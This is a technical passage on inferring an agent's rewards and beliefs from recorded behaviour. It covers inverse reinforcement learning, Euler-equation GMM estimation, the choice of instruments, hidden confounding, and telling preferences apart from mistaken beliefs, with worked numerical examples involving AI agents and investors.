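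Pirotta and Restelli remove constant and redundant features in advance, in effect giving them a weight of zero. They also require the remaining weights to be non-negative and to sum to one. This rules out a reward of zero everywhere, but the observer must already know whether the agent likes or dislikes each feature. The observer cannot learn this from the condition Dω = 0, because it still holds when the sign of every weight is reversed.

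This happens because a zero gradient is a necessary condition for an optimum, as *Model Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Structural Risk Minimization* (2023) notes, but not a sufficient one. A policy that minimises the agent's reward can also have a zero gradient. Metelli, Pirotta and Restelli add a second-order criterion in *Compatible Reward Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They construct features that span all the rewards with a zero gradient, then choose the reward that most heavily penalises departures from the observed policy.

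Sampling error creates the opposite problem, because an estimated D may have only zero in its null space. Suppose the agent's policy has a third parameter whose true row is (1, −1, −1), consistent with the ratio 2:1:1, but the observer estimates it as (1, −1, −0.8). Only zero weights now satisfy all three conditions. Pirotta and Restelli choose the weights that make the gradient as small as possible, which here are 0.48, 0.25 and 0.27, close to the true values.

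They warn that the result is reliable only if the remaining gradient is small. A large gradient may mean that there are too few runs, that the agent chose badly, or that its reward depends on something outside the list of features. When the gradient is large, the best policy for the recovered weights could be very different from the observed one.

Ramponi, Likmeta and colleagues (2020), in *Truly Batch Model-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning about Multiple Intentions*, also account for some entries of D being more precise than others. They adjust the estimated matrix until it has a null space, changing the uncertain entries most, much as GMM gives noisy averages less weight. They prove that, if the true D has the required rank and some further conditions hold, the average error has an upper limit that halves when the number of runs quadruples. But this limit is high if the rows of D are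 nearly redundant, because the observer then has little information to tell some of the weights apart.

The same calculation lets the observer sort agents into groups that share a reward, even if their policies differ. The observer has to choose the number of groups and know which agent produced each run.

Pirotta and Restelli tested their method on simulated problems similar to the cart's, with between 2 and 20 dimensions. When they supplied the policy, the method approximated the weights well from few runs, provided they subtracted a baseline from the feature totals to reduce noise. In two dimensions, 1,000 runs without a baseline gave larger errors than 10 runs with one. With 1,000 runs in five dimensions, solving directly for the null space took under 2 seconds, while a general search over weights took between 257 and 3,613 seconds.

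An observer would usually have to estimate the policy as well. Pirotta and Restelli did this in one dimension by choosing a formula and fitting its parameters to the recorded actions. The errors fell steadily with more runs when the formula was linear, which was the policy's correct form, and also when it was a cubic polynomial. With a third formula, built from bell-shaped curves, one of the three methods of estimating the gradient did not improve even with 1,000 runs.

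They also used a standard problem in which a car has to climb out of a valley. The expert acted at random 10% of the time, and the reward had 49 candidate features. With very few samples, a policy trained on the recovered reward reached the goal in fewer steps than policies from four rival methods. With more samples, it ranked in the middle. The recovered reward favoured low speeds near the goal, which slowed the car down. This experiment measured how well the resulting policy performed, not whether the reward was correct.

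All these tests assume that the agent has finished learning, whereas *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) infers the weights from an agent's successive updates to its policy.

### What each method must know

The table compares these two methods with those in the previous sections.

| Method | Environment dynamics | Formula for the policy | State in the log | Binding limits |
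|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euler equation | Only the effect of the small change | Not needed | Variables in the marginal reward, plus instruments | Not allowed |
| Choice probabilities with finite dependence | How the agent's own state changes | Not needed, but requires a distribution for the shocks | The agent's own state | Every action in the comparison needs a positive probability |
| Inverse KKT | Complete | Not needed | Every state and control in the observed stretch | Allowed if the observer knows the limits and can tell when they bind |
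| Policy gradient | Not needed | Needed | Everything the policy responds to, plus the features | The parameters must be free to move in both directions |

Of the four methods, only the policy-gradient method requires no knowledge of how the bug-fixing agent's environment responds to its actions. But the observer has to follow each run to its end, or until discounting makes the rest negligible. The feature totals then include the effects of every later chance event, such as a server failure, so estimates from long runs can be very noisy. An Euler equation avoids most of that noise because it uses only neighbouring steps.

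## Classifying the unobserved disturbances and choosing instruments

In recorded data, a first-order condition never holds exactly, however well the agent chose. The data alone rarely show why its two sides differ, but the observer has to decide, because the cause determines which variables can serve as instruments.

Return to the agent that divides a budget over time, say a budget of compute credits. With the power formula for marginal reward, taking logarithms of its Euler equation gives

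ρ log(cₜ₊₁/cₜ) = log β + log Rₜ₊₁ + error

An instrument is valid if it is uncorrelated with everything in the error. The table lists what the error can contain.

| Part of the error | Instruments that remain valid |
|---|---|
| Forecast error | Anything the agent knew when it chose |
| Information that the agent had and the observer lacks | Anything that both of them knew |
| Unobserved reward shock | Variables unrelated to the shock, which may exclude all of the agent's own choices |
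| Measurement error | Earlier records, if recording errors are independent over time |
| Random execution of the chosen action | Variables from before the slip, if slips are independent over time |

### Missing information and hidden preferences

An agent may save credits because it has read that compute prices are about to fall, while the observer has no record of that news. Robert Shiller suggested in his 1972 dissertation on interest rates that such omitted information could produce an economist's error term. Hansen and Sargent (1979), in *Formulating and Estimating Dynamic Linear Rational Expectations Models*, asked what error terms represent. Hansen recalls that in the version published in 1980, they contrasted Shiller's kind of error with variables that the economist does not see but that enter the economic relation itself.

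Information that the agent has but the observer lacks does not change the agent's Euler equation, so by the law of iterated expectations the error still averages to zero given anything they both knew. A hidden variable in the Euler equation itself changes what the agent is trying to do. For example, credits may be worth more to the agent today because it has urgent work, and that urgency may be correlated with the return, the budget or past spending.

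The earlier example with two returns shows how much this can distort the estimates. The agent had ρ = 2 and β = 0.95, and its spending grew by 7.2% when the gross return on saved credits was 1.21 and fell by 2.5% when it was 1.00. Now suppose that the operator paid the high return because demand was heavy, and that the agent had urgent work at the same time. The urgency adds 0.10 to the logarithm of the agent's marginal reward and has passed by the next period. The agent therefore spends more immediately, and its spending grows by only 2.0% instead of 7.2%. An observer who does not know about the urgency would estimate ρ = 4.2 and β = 0.90. The fit would not reveal the error, because two observations always fit two unknowns exactly.

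Garber and King made this objection to Hansen and Singleton's method within a year of its publication. *Deep Structural Excavation?* (1983) argues that the method only appears to let a researcher study one market participant without specifying the rest of the economy. If the agent's objective shifts in ways the researcher cannot see, the method has serious identification and estimation problems. To solve them, the researcher must already know of variables that are exogenous to the agent. The older analysis of supply and demand has the same requirement, since estimating a demand curve requires something that shifts supply alone.

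The critique is correct that a lagged return or lagged spending is automatically a valid instrument only if the error is pure forecast error, which assumes there are no reward shocks. But the observer still does not need a full environment model. Knowing one variable that affects the agent's situation and is unrelated to its reward shocks is much less demanding than knowing how every relevant state evolves.

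Omitted information is also more harmful when choices are discrete. The Euler equation depends only on averages, but the choice-probability methods take the logarithm of a probability, and the logarithm of an average generally differs from the average of the logarithms. This is why the runs in which the agent had private evidence about its patch caused trouble earlier, even though that evidence did not change the agent's reward function.

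### How long a reward shock lasts

Whether the agent's own past choices can serve as instruments depends on how persistent the reward shock is. Let η (eta) be the shock to the logarithm of marginal reward, so that u′(cₜ) = exp(ηₜ) × cₜ^(−ρ). The shock now appears on both sides of the Euler equation, and the error in the logarithmic version becomes

ηₜ₊₁ − ηₜ − forecast error

apart from a constant. Suppose that the shock follows the rule

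ηₜ₊₁ = φηₜ + νₜ₊₁

where φ (phi) measures persistence and ν (nu) is a new, unpredictable shock in each period. Substituting this rule gives

(φ − 1)ηₜ + νₜ₊₁ − forecast error

Both ν and the forecast error arrive after the agent has chosen, so they are uncorrelated with anything it knew at the time. Only (φ − 1)ηₜ can invalidate an instrument the agent knew about.

If φ = 1, that term disappears. A permanent change in how much the agent values spending raises the marginal reward equally in both periods, so it gives the agent no reason to shift spending between them. The agent's current choice is then a valid instrument, as it would be without reward shocks.

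If φ = 0, the error contains −ηₜ. The agent's current spending responds to ηₜ, so it is not a valid instrument. But its spending in the previous period depended on earlier shocks, which are unrelated to ηₜ, so the observer only has to lag the instruments by one period.

If φ = 0.5, the error contains −0.5ηₜ, and ηₜ includes half of the previous shock, a quarter of the one before that, and so on. Every past choice responded to one of those shocks, so the agent's past choices are not valid instruments at any lag.

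The next table gives the correlation between the error and a choice that moves one-for-one with the shock at the time of choosing. The table leaves out other sources of forecast error, which would make every non-zero correlation smaller.

| When the agent made the choice | φ = 0 | φ = 0.5 | φ = 0.9 | φ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current period | −0.71 | −0.50 | −0.22 | 0 |
| One period earlier | 0 | −0.25 | −0.20 | 0 |
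| Two periods earlier | 0 | −0.13 | −0.18 | 0 |
| Three periods earlier | 0 | −0.06 | −0.16 | 0 |

The bias depends on the instrument's correlation with the error relative to its correlation with the variable it stands in for. With φ = 0.5, the first correlation halves at each lag, but the second also falls, because older choices are less informative about the agent's present situation. If both halve at each lag, using an older choice as the instrument leaves the bias unchanged.

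An observer who is confident about the rule for η can remove the persistent part. Subtracting φ times the previous period's equation from the current one turns the shock terms into νₜ₊₁ − νₜ. Choices made in the previous period or earlier are then valid instruments again, whatever the value of φ. However, the subtraction adds an unknown, φ, to estimate and makes the equation noisier. If the shock is really the sum of a lasting part and a fleeting one, the rule is wrong and the subtraction does not remove the persistence.

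### Recording errors and random execution

The logarithmic form is popular in work on household surveys for a different reason. In *Euler Equation Estimation on Micro Data*, Alan, Atalay and Crossley (2012) explain that researchers usually linearise the equation so that standard methods can deal with the measurement error pervasive in such data.

In the original equation, recording errors do not cancel. Suppose spending records have normally distributed errors of about 10% in either direction, independent over time. Because the equation raises spending growth to the power −ρ, understating growth raises the result more than overstating it by the same proportion lowers it. With ρ = 2, the average that should equal 1 is instead exp(2² × 0.1²), or about 1.04. An observer who knew ρ would then estimate β as 0.91 instead of 0.95, and more data would not correct this bias.

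In the logarithmic equation, the same recording errors add to the growth rate and average to zero. Recorded current spending is still an invalid instrument, because its recording error also affects the growth rate. Spending recorded one period earlier is valid if the errors are independent across periods. If a faulty meter overstates spending for weeks, the errors are correlated, and the problem resembles the one with φ = 0.5.

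Taking logarithms adds a term to the equation that depends on risk, because the average of a logarithm is lower than the logarithm of the average by roughly half the variance of the surprise. If the variance is 0.04 for agents with small reserves and 0.01 for agents with large ones, the constant in the equation differs by 0.015 between the two groups. That is almost a third of the size of log β, which is −0.051 at β = 0.95. Reserves are then an invalid instrument, even though the agent knew them when it chose.

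The published version of *Euler Equation Estimation on Micro Data* confirms earlier simulations in which linearised estimation worked reasonably well, given long time series and enough variation in interest rates. But the estimates become more biased and less precise when the simulated agents are moderately impatient. In practice, a researcher can get a long enough series only by tracking group averages, such as those of people born in the same years, across successive surveys.

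Random errors in execution can look like measurement error. An agent that means to spend 100 credits but accidentally spends 104 leaves the same spending record as one that spends 100 when the meter wrongly records 104. Only the accident takes the extra 4 credits out of the budget, so a record of the remaining budget can help the observer tell the two apart.

For discrete choices, the observer has to know whether the agent benefits from the randomness in its behaviour. For example, two agents might both continue 80% of the time and submit the other 20%. The first has unobserved reward shocks and submits when they make submitting more attractive. The second trembles, meaning that it sometimes takes an action by accident and gains nothing from the accident. We assume that its accidents become rarer the more reward they forfeit, by the same formula that links rewards to choice probabilities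 for the first agent.

With the value of submitting set to zero, the log-odds of 1.39 are the value of continuing for both agents. The trembling agent gets this 80% of the time, so the value of its position is 0.8 × 1.39 = 1.11. For the other agent, whose shocks have mean zero, the value is −ln 0.2 = 1.61. This is 0.50 higher because the agent also receives the favourable shocks that led it to each choice, which average 0.22 when it continues and 1.61 when it submits. The gap always equals the entropy of the choice, −Σ p ln p.

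The gap affects the estimated reward because the observer subtracts the value of the next step. In the earlier continue-or-submit example, the estimated reward for one more step was 0.30 with mean-zero shocks. If the agent trembles instead, the same record implies a reward of 0.85. If its accidents occur at a fixed rate regardless of how much value the agent loses, the observer can infer from the probabilities which action it prefers, but not by how much.

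The observer could distinguish the two agents by offering each a choice between a menu with one action and a menu with two equally good ones. The agent with reward shocks could pick whichever action had the better shock, so it would sacrifice up to ln 2 (about 0.69) units of reward for the larger menu, while the trembling agent would sacrifice nothing.

### Many copies facing the same surprise

Even a pure forecast error can cause problems when many agents face the same surprise, as it did in the simulated markets. The econometrician Gary Chamberlain raised this problem for Euler equations estimated on panels of households, and it also arises with many copies of one AI agent.

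Suppose that each copy's forecast error is the sum of a surprise that hits every copy in the same period and one that hits only that copy. With N copies over T periods, the variance of the average error is

(variance of the shared part)/T + (variance of the individual part)/(NT)

if the shared surprises are independent from one period to the next. Adding copies reduces only the second term. If both parts have a standard deviation of 0.10, the average error over 1,000 copies in one period has a standard deviation of 0.10. With 50 copies over 20 periods, it falls to 0.023, and with one copy over 1,000 periods to 0.0045, although the number of observations is the same.

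The single-period estimate will look precise even when it is wrong. If an outage pushes every error up by 0.10, an observer who knows ρ will estimate a true β of 0.95 as 0.86. The copies will vary around their shared average by only 0.10, so the usual formula will give a standard error of less than 0.003.

Subtracting each period's average across copies removes a surprise only if it affects every copy equally. Say the outage raises the error by 0.15 for agents in large codebases and by 0.05 for agents in small ones, with equal numbers of each. After the subtraction, errors of +0.05 and −0.05 remain. They correlate perfectly with codebase size, which the agent knew in advance and which would otherwise have been a valid instrument. The observer needs more periods, or copies in environments separate enough that no single surprise affects them all.

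### Finding a valid instrument

To meet Garber and King's requirement, the observer must find something that affects the agent's opportunities but has nothing to do with its reward shocks. The high return in the compute example fails because the operator set it in response to demand. A change in the return that the operator scheduled a year earlier would be a better candidate, provided nobody chose the date with busy periods in mind.

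Kalouptsidi and colleagues list three sources of instruments: suppliers' costs, as in their simulated market; past values of observed states, as in their taxi study; and quasi-experiments, such as a rule change that affects only some agents.

Their estimator still has trouble with persistent hidden states that belong to one agent. Kalouptsidi and colleagues call persistent unobserved states a widespread problem without a standard solution, and the alternatives they review each make a strong assumption:

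- Hiroyuki Kasahara and Katsumi Shimotsu assume that agents belong to a fixed number of types and never change type.
- Yingyao Hu and Matthew Shum let the hidden state change, but it has to be a single variable with as many possible values as there are actions.
- Steven Berry and Giovanni Compiani use past values of outside conditions as instruments, which requires those conditions to evolve independently of the hidden state. For discrete choices, this narrows the reward parameters only to a range.

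The J test checks only whether the instruments agree. If the operator sets both the return and the limit on saved credits in response to demand, the two instruments may give the same wrong value of ρ and a low J. Agreement is more reassuring when the instruments come from unrelated sources, because they are then less likely to give the same wrong value.

An observer who controls the agent's environment can create an instrument by setting the return with a coin toss. Urgent work will then be equally common at both returns, so it cancels from the comparison and ρ comes out at 2 again. Randomising across copies of the agent within one period also removes a surprise that affects all of them equally. For the method to work, the agent must learn the return before it chooses and behave as it would if the return had changed for ordinary reasons. The results apply only to the range of returns that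 the experiment covers. The coin toss makes the return a valid instrument, but not the agent's past spending.

If the hidden variable stays constant within a run, differencing removes it without any experiment. For example, if the agent is more patient in some runs than in others, each run has its own log β, which disappears when the previous period's equation is subtracted from the current one. The new error contains forecast errors from both periods, so the instruments have to date from before the earlier error was realised. Subtracting the run's average instead would be a mistake in a short run, because that average includes later surprises, which affect later choices, and would bring them into the error for every period. Any form of differencing also discards whatever the observer could have learned from lasting differences between runs.

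### Settling for a range

Eduardo Morales and his co-authors made a kind of comparison for exporting firms that economists call a *moment inequality*. It assumes the agent expected its choice to be at least as good as the alternative. Kalouptsidi and colleagues also credit Michael Dickstein with pioneering the method.

Suppose that before submitting each patch, the agent can accept or decline one optional review. A review raises the chance that the patch works but lowers the agent's payoff by c, measured in the same units as that chance. The observer also runs the declined reviews to see how much they would have helped. If declined reviews would have raised the chance by 0.03 on average, and accepted ones raised it by 0.09, then c lies between 0.03 and 0.09.

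Large errors in the agent's forecasts of individual reviews do not matter if its expectations are correct on average. Its choice depended only on what it expected, so the errors then average to zero among both the accepted and the declined reviews.

A reward shock breaks this argument. Suppose c is 0.06 and every review raises the chance by 0.08. Circumstances the observer can't see add 0.04 to the cost in half of the cases and subtract 0.04 in the other half. The agent declines when the cost is 0.10 and accepts when it is 0.02. The declined reviews would have raised the chance by 0.08, so the observer infers that c is at least 0.08. The accepted reviews also raised it by 0.08, so the observer infers that c is at most 0.08. Together, the inequalities seem to show that c is exactly 0.08, although its true value is 0.06.

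Differencing can rescue the method if the shock is the same throughout a run. Say that a review costs the agent κ (kappa) per minute, plus an unknown amount s that is constant within the run, and that the agent knows the gains in advance. In one run, it accepts a four-minute review worth 0.12 and declines a one-minute review worth 0.05:

0.12 − 4κ − s ≥ 0

0.05 − κ − s ≤ 0

Subtracting the second line from the first eliminates s and leaves 0.07 − 3κ ≥ 0, so κ is at most 0.023. In another run, the agent accepts a one-minute review worth 0.05 and declines a five-minute review worth 0.09. The same subtraction gives a κ of at least 0.010.

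Kalouptsidi and colleagues cite Ariel Pakes for this kind of case. A shock that changes between the two reviews would bring back the selection effect.

Observers can also keep a full model and test how much their conclusions depend on its assumptions about hidden variables. Chen (2025), in *Robust Structural Estimation under Misspecified Latent-State Dynamics*, starts from a standard assumption about persistence, usually the same rule as for η above. He then considers every other process that is within a chosen statistical distance of it and leaves the hidden variable's long-run distribution unchanged, and calculates the highest and lowest values the answer can take across these processes.

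The width of the range depends on the question. In a model of demand for new cars in three countries, changing the assumption moved the estimated response to prices by at most 15%, with the largest change in Germany. But the estimated benefit to German consumers of an extra $3,000 subsidy for electric cars moved by up to 103%, compared with about 25% in Britain and France. In the worst case, the benefit in Germany was still at least $309 million.

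Chen also studies New York taxi drivers. He takes the reward parameters from Kalouptsidi and colleagues' estimator. To calculate how much drivers' hours respond to a temporary change in pay, he must also assume how hidden shocks evolve. The estimated response changed by up to 77% for weekday drivers and 43% for weekend drivers, depending on that assumption.

### Missing context in inverse reinforcement learning

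Inverse reinforcement learning has mostly treated unexplained variation in behaviour as noise or as an entropy bonus. Some researchers now study variation caused by something the agent saw but the data omit. They call this *hidden confounding* if the omitted factor also affects the outcome.

Suppose a driver brakes because the car in front is slowing down, but the recording does not show that car. Traffic slows more often in the rain, so the driver brakes at 50% of moments on wet roads and 10% on dry ones, a difference of 2.2 in log-odds. An observer who fits a reward to the recording will conclude that the driver values braking on wet roads for its own sake, and will predict frequent braking in the rain even when the road is empty.

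The omission matters less if the recording includes the distance to the car in front and the driver reacts only to that. Researchers can represent such claims in a causal diagram, which shows which variables, including hidden ones, affect which others. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, give a complete condition on the diagram for when a learner can match the expert's performance by copying recorded behaviour. They extend it to inverse reinforcement learning, where partial knowledge of the reward's form can let the learner do better than the expert. But matching the expert's performance is a different goal from finding out what the expert wanted, and the observer has to supply the diagram.

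In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) ask how much information must be missing from the data if the expert acted almost optimally. In their example, doctors prescribe Treatment A when blood pressure is low, which is 25% of the time, and Treatment B otherwise. If the data omit blood pressure, an analyst using a standard method may conclude that B is better and that a quarter of the decisions are mistakes.

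The method first fits one reward function to the recorded data. It then holds that function fixed and gives each trajectory its own adjustments to the reward, near particular points in the space of recorded observations. A penalty keeps the adjustments as small as possible while they bring the recorded actions close to optimal. The average total adjustment per trajectory measures how much context may be missing.

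The table shows how often the fitted policy matched the expert's action before and after the adjustments. For the navigation tasks, accuracy is measured only in the areas where hidden information affected the decision.

| Task and recorded information | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Size of adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, one decision | 67.9% | 99.6% | 1.2 |
| Navigation, two decisions with one hidden cause | 59.6% | 98.4% | 1.1 |
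| Navigation, two decisions with separate hidden causes | 59.4% | 97.1% | 2.7 |
| Simulated cancer treatment, all features but one | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
| Simulated cancer treatment, time only | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care, all recorded features | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care, time and weak predictors | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Intensive care, time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

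The navigation results are the most convincing because the hidden information is known. Two decisions that depend on one hidden fact need about the same adjustment as a single decision, while two that depend on separate facts need more than twice as much. In the intensive care data, which record how clinicians treated low blood pressure, adding the useful features cuts the measure by more than half, while adding features that predict little barely changes it.

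The improvement in accuracy is weaker evidence, because the adjustments are fitted to the same actions the method is then meant to match. Each intensive care stay has up to 120 adjustments, one for each of four treatments at 30 time points. Benac and colleagues note that the method may become hard to use when the recorded state has many dimensions, which would be a problem for an agent that reads and writes text. The size of the adjustments also depends on how random the expert is assumed to be, so they can be compared only when that setting stays the same.

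The method cannot separate the two kinds of error that Hansen and Sargent contrasted. It represents missing information as a change in the reward, so an unrecorded blood pressure reading and a doctor's private preference for Treatment A can produce the same adjustment. A doctor's occasional mistakes would also require an adjustment. The observer has to assume that every doctor has the same objective and pursues it well in order to attribute the whole adjustment to missing information.

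## Separating what the agent wants from what it expects

So far, the assumption of rational expectations has let the observer use recorded outcomes in place of the agent's beliefs. This is why the observer can use an Euler equation without modelling the environment.

Economists with a complete economic model can solve it to work out what people expect. Those using GMM have no such solution, so they assume instead, as Hansen explains, that people's beliefs agree with the historical record.

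Methods very different from GMM rely on the same assumption. Rawat and Rust point out that model-free inverse reinforcement learning makes it implicitly, because it learns from the transitions that occurred rather than those the agent expected. The policy-gradient method also makes it. It tests whether a different policy would have led to better real outcomes, which is often the case when the agent has mistaken beliefs.

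### A wrong belief can look like an unusual preference

Suppose that the agent with a compute budget is deciding how many credits to carry forward. An extra saved credit will bring a discounted marginal reward of G if things go well and B if they go badly. Both outcomes are equally likely, but the agent gives the good one a probability of 0.7. It saves until the marginal reward from spending now equals

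0.7 G + 0.3 B = 0.5 × (1.4 G) + 0.5 × (0.6 B)

The right-hand side describes a correctly informed agent whose marginal reward is 1.4 times as high in the good state and 0.6 times as high in the bad one. The two agents save the same amount, so the observer cannot tell from the log which of them produced it.

The same rewriting works for any number of outcomes. Let p(x) be the true probability of outcome x, let q(x) be the probability the agent gives it, and let m(x) = q(x)/p(x). This *likelihood ratio* is 1.4 and 0.6 in the example. Averaging anything with the agent's probabilities is the same as multiplying it by m and averaging with the true ones, so the Euler equation becomes

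u′(cₜ) = βE[m Rₜ₊₁ u′(cₜ₊₁)]

where E now uses the true probabilities. Only the product of m and u′ affects what the agent does. (The rewriting fails if the agent fears something that can never happen. Then p(x) is zero, and no multiplier on real outcomes can reproduce the fear.)

An observer who leaves out m will attribute its effects to the remaining parameters. For example, if the agent overestimates the payoff from saving by 5% in every situation, the observer will estimate β as 0.9975 when its true value is 0.95.

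Mistaking what an agent expects for what it wants can reverse an audit's conclusion. Suppose that the bug-fixing agent may take at most one more step before it submits, and that its log-odds of continuing are 5 times the gain it expects in the chance of success, minus 0.3. By its own standards, a step is worth taking if it adds at least 0.06 to that chance. But the agent believes that each step achieves twice what it really does. An observer who relates its choices to the real gains will find a slope of 10 instead of 5, and a threshold of 0.03 instead of 0.06. The agent will appear to care unusually strongly about working patches, when it is only overconfident about its own work. If it learned how much its steps really achieve, it would stop sooner, whereas an agent that did care that strongly and already had accurate beliefs would carry on as before.

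### Pessimism or fear of risk?

Economists met this problem in the stock market, where explaining the high return on stocks required a risk aversion coefficient, ρ, of 25 or more. Hansen reinterprets such figures by using a likelihood ratio to represent distortion in investors' beliefs. Asset prices let researchers recover only the product of this ratio and investors' preferences. If researchers assume that beliefs are undistorted, they may mistake pessimism for extreme risk aversion.

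Even mild pessimism can make the error large. Suppose stocks beat a safe asset by 13 percentage points in good years and trail it by 8 in bad ones, and an investor spends 4% more in good years than in bad ones. Good and bad years are equally likely, but the investor gives good years a probability of only 0.4. For one more dollar in stocks, the investor weighs 0.4 × 13 = 5.2 cents in good years against 0.6 × 8 = 4.8 cents in bad years. These balance if a cent is worth 8% more in bad years, which implies a ρ of 2. An observer using the true probabilities compares 6.5 cents with 4 and concludes that a cent is worth over 60% more in bad years, which implies a ρ of about 12.

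Spending hardly differs between good and bad years, so it takes a very high ρ to match the direct effect of a small change in probability. Each row of the table explains the investor's choice equally well.

| ρ | Probability the investor gives to good years | Good years expected in 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.38 | 11 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 12 |
| 5 | 0.43 | 13 |
| 12 | 0.50 | 15 |
| 20 | 0.57 | 17 |

Thirty years of evidence would not make any of these beliefs implausible. If good and bad years are equally likely, between 10 and 20 of the 30 will be good about 96% of the time.

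Hansen suggests using this kind of calculation to limit the belief distortions a researcher can assume. The researcher finds the smallest distortion that would reconcile the data with a reasonable reward function, then asks how easily an investor could have detected the error. One measure is how fast the chance of confusing the distorted beliefs with the correct ones shrinks as data accumulate. For probabilities of 0.4 and 0.5, the long-run rate is about half a percent per year of data, so an investor could hold the mistaken belief for a lifetime. Hansen does not want researchers to choose the distortion m freely, because "animal spirits" can then explain each puzzle in isolation without producing a model that anyone can test.

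### Estimating beliefs and rewards together

If the observer treats the agent's beliefs as unknown, it must infer them as well as the rewards. With n states and k actions, the agent has n × k × (n − 1) independent beliefs about what follows each action and n × k rewards. The observer has only n × (k − 1) independent choice probabilities from which to infer them. With 100 states and 4 actions, there are 40,000 unknowns and 300 observed quantities.

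Rawat and Rust's survey, whose subtitle mentions both preferences and beliefs, contains no new data, estimates or theorem for separating them. It describes studies that assume one in order to infer the other. In a study of professional tennis, Axel Anderson, Rust and two co-authors assume that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. Given this reward and some restrictions on the form of beliefs, the direction of each serve is evidence of how the server thinks direction affects the chance of winning. They conclude that distorted beliefs explain why professionals serve suboptimally.

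This conclusion depends on the assumed reward. A server with accurate beliefs might choose the same serves if they also wanted to save energy for the next game. Researchers have more control over what is at stake in laboratory experiments. Rawat and Rust cite one in which subjects chose poorly because their beliefs departed from Bayes' rule.

Cognitive scientists have tried to infer an agent's desires and beliefs together. In the *Bayesian theory of mind* developed by Chris Baker and colleagues, an agent plans using beliefs that may be false, and updates them as it sees more. Its reactions to what it sees help to separate what it wants from what it expects. If an agent opens a folder called "tests", finds it empty and immediately leaves, it probably wanted tests and expected to find them there, since it would have had no reason to open a folder it knew was empty. But the observer has to know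 what the agent could see at each moment and how it learns from what it sees.

William Hoiles and co-authors study agents that must use attention or effort to get information. Their method tests whether any pairing of a reward function and a cost of information could explain the recorded choices, and recovers such a pair if one exists. In this model, an agent that overlooks something may have decided that looking was not worth the effort, which is different from holding a false belief or not caring.

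### When the agent's way of planning is also unknown

An agent can want sensible things, have accurate beliefs and still choose badly. Rawat and Rust note that little work has been done on telling whether suboptimal behaviour comes from irrational beliefs or an inability to optimise. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) argues that behaviour alone cannot settle such questions.

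They call the agent's way of turning a reward function into a policy its *planner*. The observer sees only the policy and wants to split it into a planner and a reward. For the agent that submits its patch after three steps, all of the following splits fit:

- The agent maximises its reward, and gets a reward for doing exactly what it does.
- The agent minimises its reward, and gets a penalty for doing exactly what it does.
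- The agent ignores its reward, which is zero, and follows a fixed rule that happens to produce this behaviour.

Watching the agent in a second environment does not help the observer choose between these explanations, because each can account for whatever the agent does in every environment. The observer could still use a second environment to rule out many shaping terms.

We cannot reject the three false explanations above for being more complicated than the true one, which is how scientists usually reject contrived explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward. Suppose the shortest program for the true pair is a million characters long. Running it produces the agent's policy, so the policy takes at most slightly more than a million characters to describe. Turning the policy into any of the three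 false explanations takes only a few more lines, such as "reward whatever this policy does". The false explanations can therefore never be much longer than the true one, and they may well be shorter because they do not have to record which of the agent's actions were mistakes.

Preferring simpler explanations helps even less in deciding whether an agent likes or dislikes what it brings about. Reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner reverse it back produces the same behaviour and barely lengthens the program.

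The argument is limited because "a few more lines" is a constant that depends on the programming language, and somebody could design a language in which the true explanation is much shorter than the others. The theorem also does not show that all explanations are equally plausible, only that an observer who prefers one is relying on something besides behaviour and simplicity, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption. Using an Euler equation already involves one such assumption, that the agent maximises expected discounted reward. This rules out agents that minimise or ignore their reward. The observer must also restrict the reward function to rule out one that rewards the agent for whatever it does.

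### Where the missing information can come from

An observer who doubts that the agent is fully rational can allow for one kind of mistake. For the overconfident bug-fixer, the observer might assume that it overestimates every gain by the same factor. This adds one unknown, which the observer can determine with evidence from another setting.

A good way to separate the two is to give the agent a choice that requires no forecasting. The observer could offer it a finished patch with a displayed success rate of 0.70, or a better one with a displayed rate of 0.80 if it waits one step. Varying the second rate would reveal the true slope of 5 and the true threshold of 0.06. Ordinary runs give a slope of 10, which is twice the true value, so the agent overestimates its own progress by a factor of two. This method works only if the agent trusts the displayed rates and dislikes a step of waiting as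 much as a step of work.

An agent's beliefs can also cancel out of a comparison. If the agent chooses between two bonuses that are both paid only when its patch works, its estimate of the patch's chance of working scales the value of both bonuses equally. Its choice therefore shows which bonus it prefers, even if it is overconfident about the patch.

The observer can also ask the agent for its probabilities. In the first example, if the agent reports 0.7, the observer can calculate the likelihood ratios of 1.4 and 0.6. Multiplying the outcomes by these ratios before averaging restores the moment restriction. Hansen cites Monika Piazzesi and Martin Schneider, who replaced rational expectations with forecasts based on surveys. He also notes a weakness of earlier work with data on beliefs, which didn't explain how to predict the effects of a new policy. A survey doesn't record what people would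 expect under different rules. The agent also may not act on the probability it reports.

The assumption of rational expectations is most believable when the agent has long experience of a stable environment. After learning from 10,000 outcomes, an agent would know a probability of 0.5 to within about 0.01. This does not apply to rare events, or to an agent that never finds out how its choices turned out. Competition does not reliably remove mistaken beliefs either, and Hansen points to models in which investors with distorted beliefs survive in the long run. The observer can compare the agent's early and late choices. If its apparent preferences change with experience and then settle, mistaken beliefs are a likely cause, although a real change in preferences could look the same.

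### Agents that do not maximise an expected value

Some agents have accurate beliefs but do not weigh outcomes by their probabilities in the usual way. An *ambiguity-averse* agent is unsure which probabilities are right and chooses the plan that does best in the worst case. If the investor in the stock example thinks the probability of a good year is between 0.4 and 0.6, they will plan for 0.4. Their choices then match those of a pessimist with a ρ of 2 and those of a correctly informed investor with a ρ of 12. Hansen notes that in simple enough environments the agent may learn which probabilities are right, so this caution can fade.

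A different problem arises with *recursive utility*. In the usual power formula, ρ controls both how much the agent dislikes risk and how much it dislikes uneven spending over time. Recursive utility gives risk its own parameter, γ. The Euler equation then multiplies the marginal reward in the next period by

(V′/C)^(ρ − γ)

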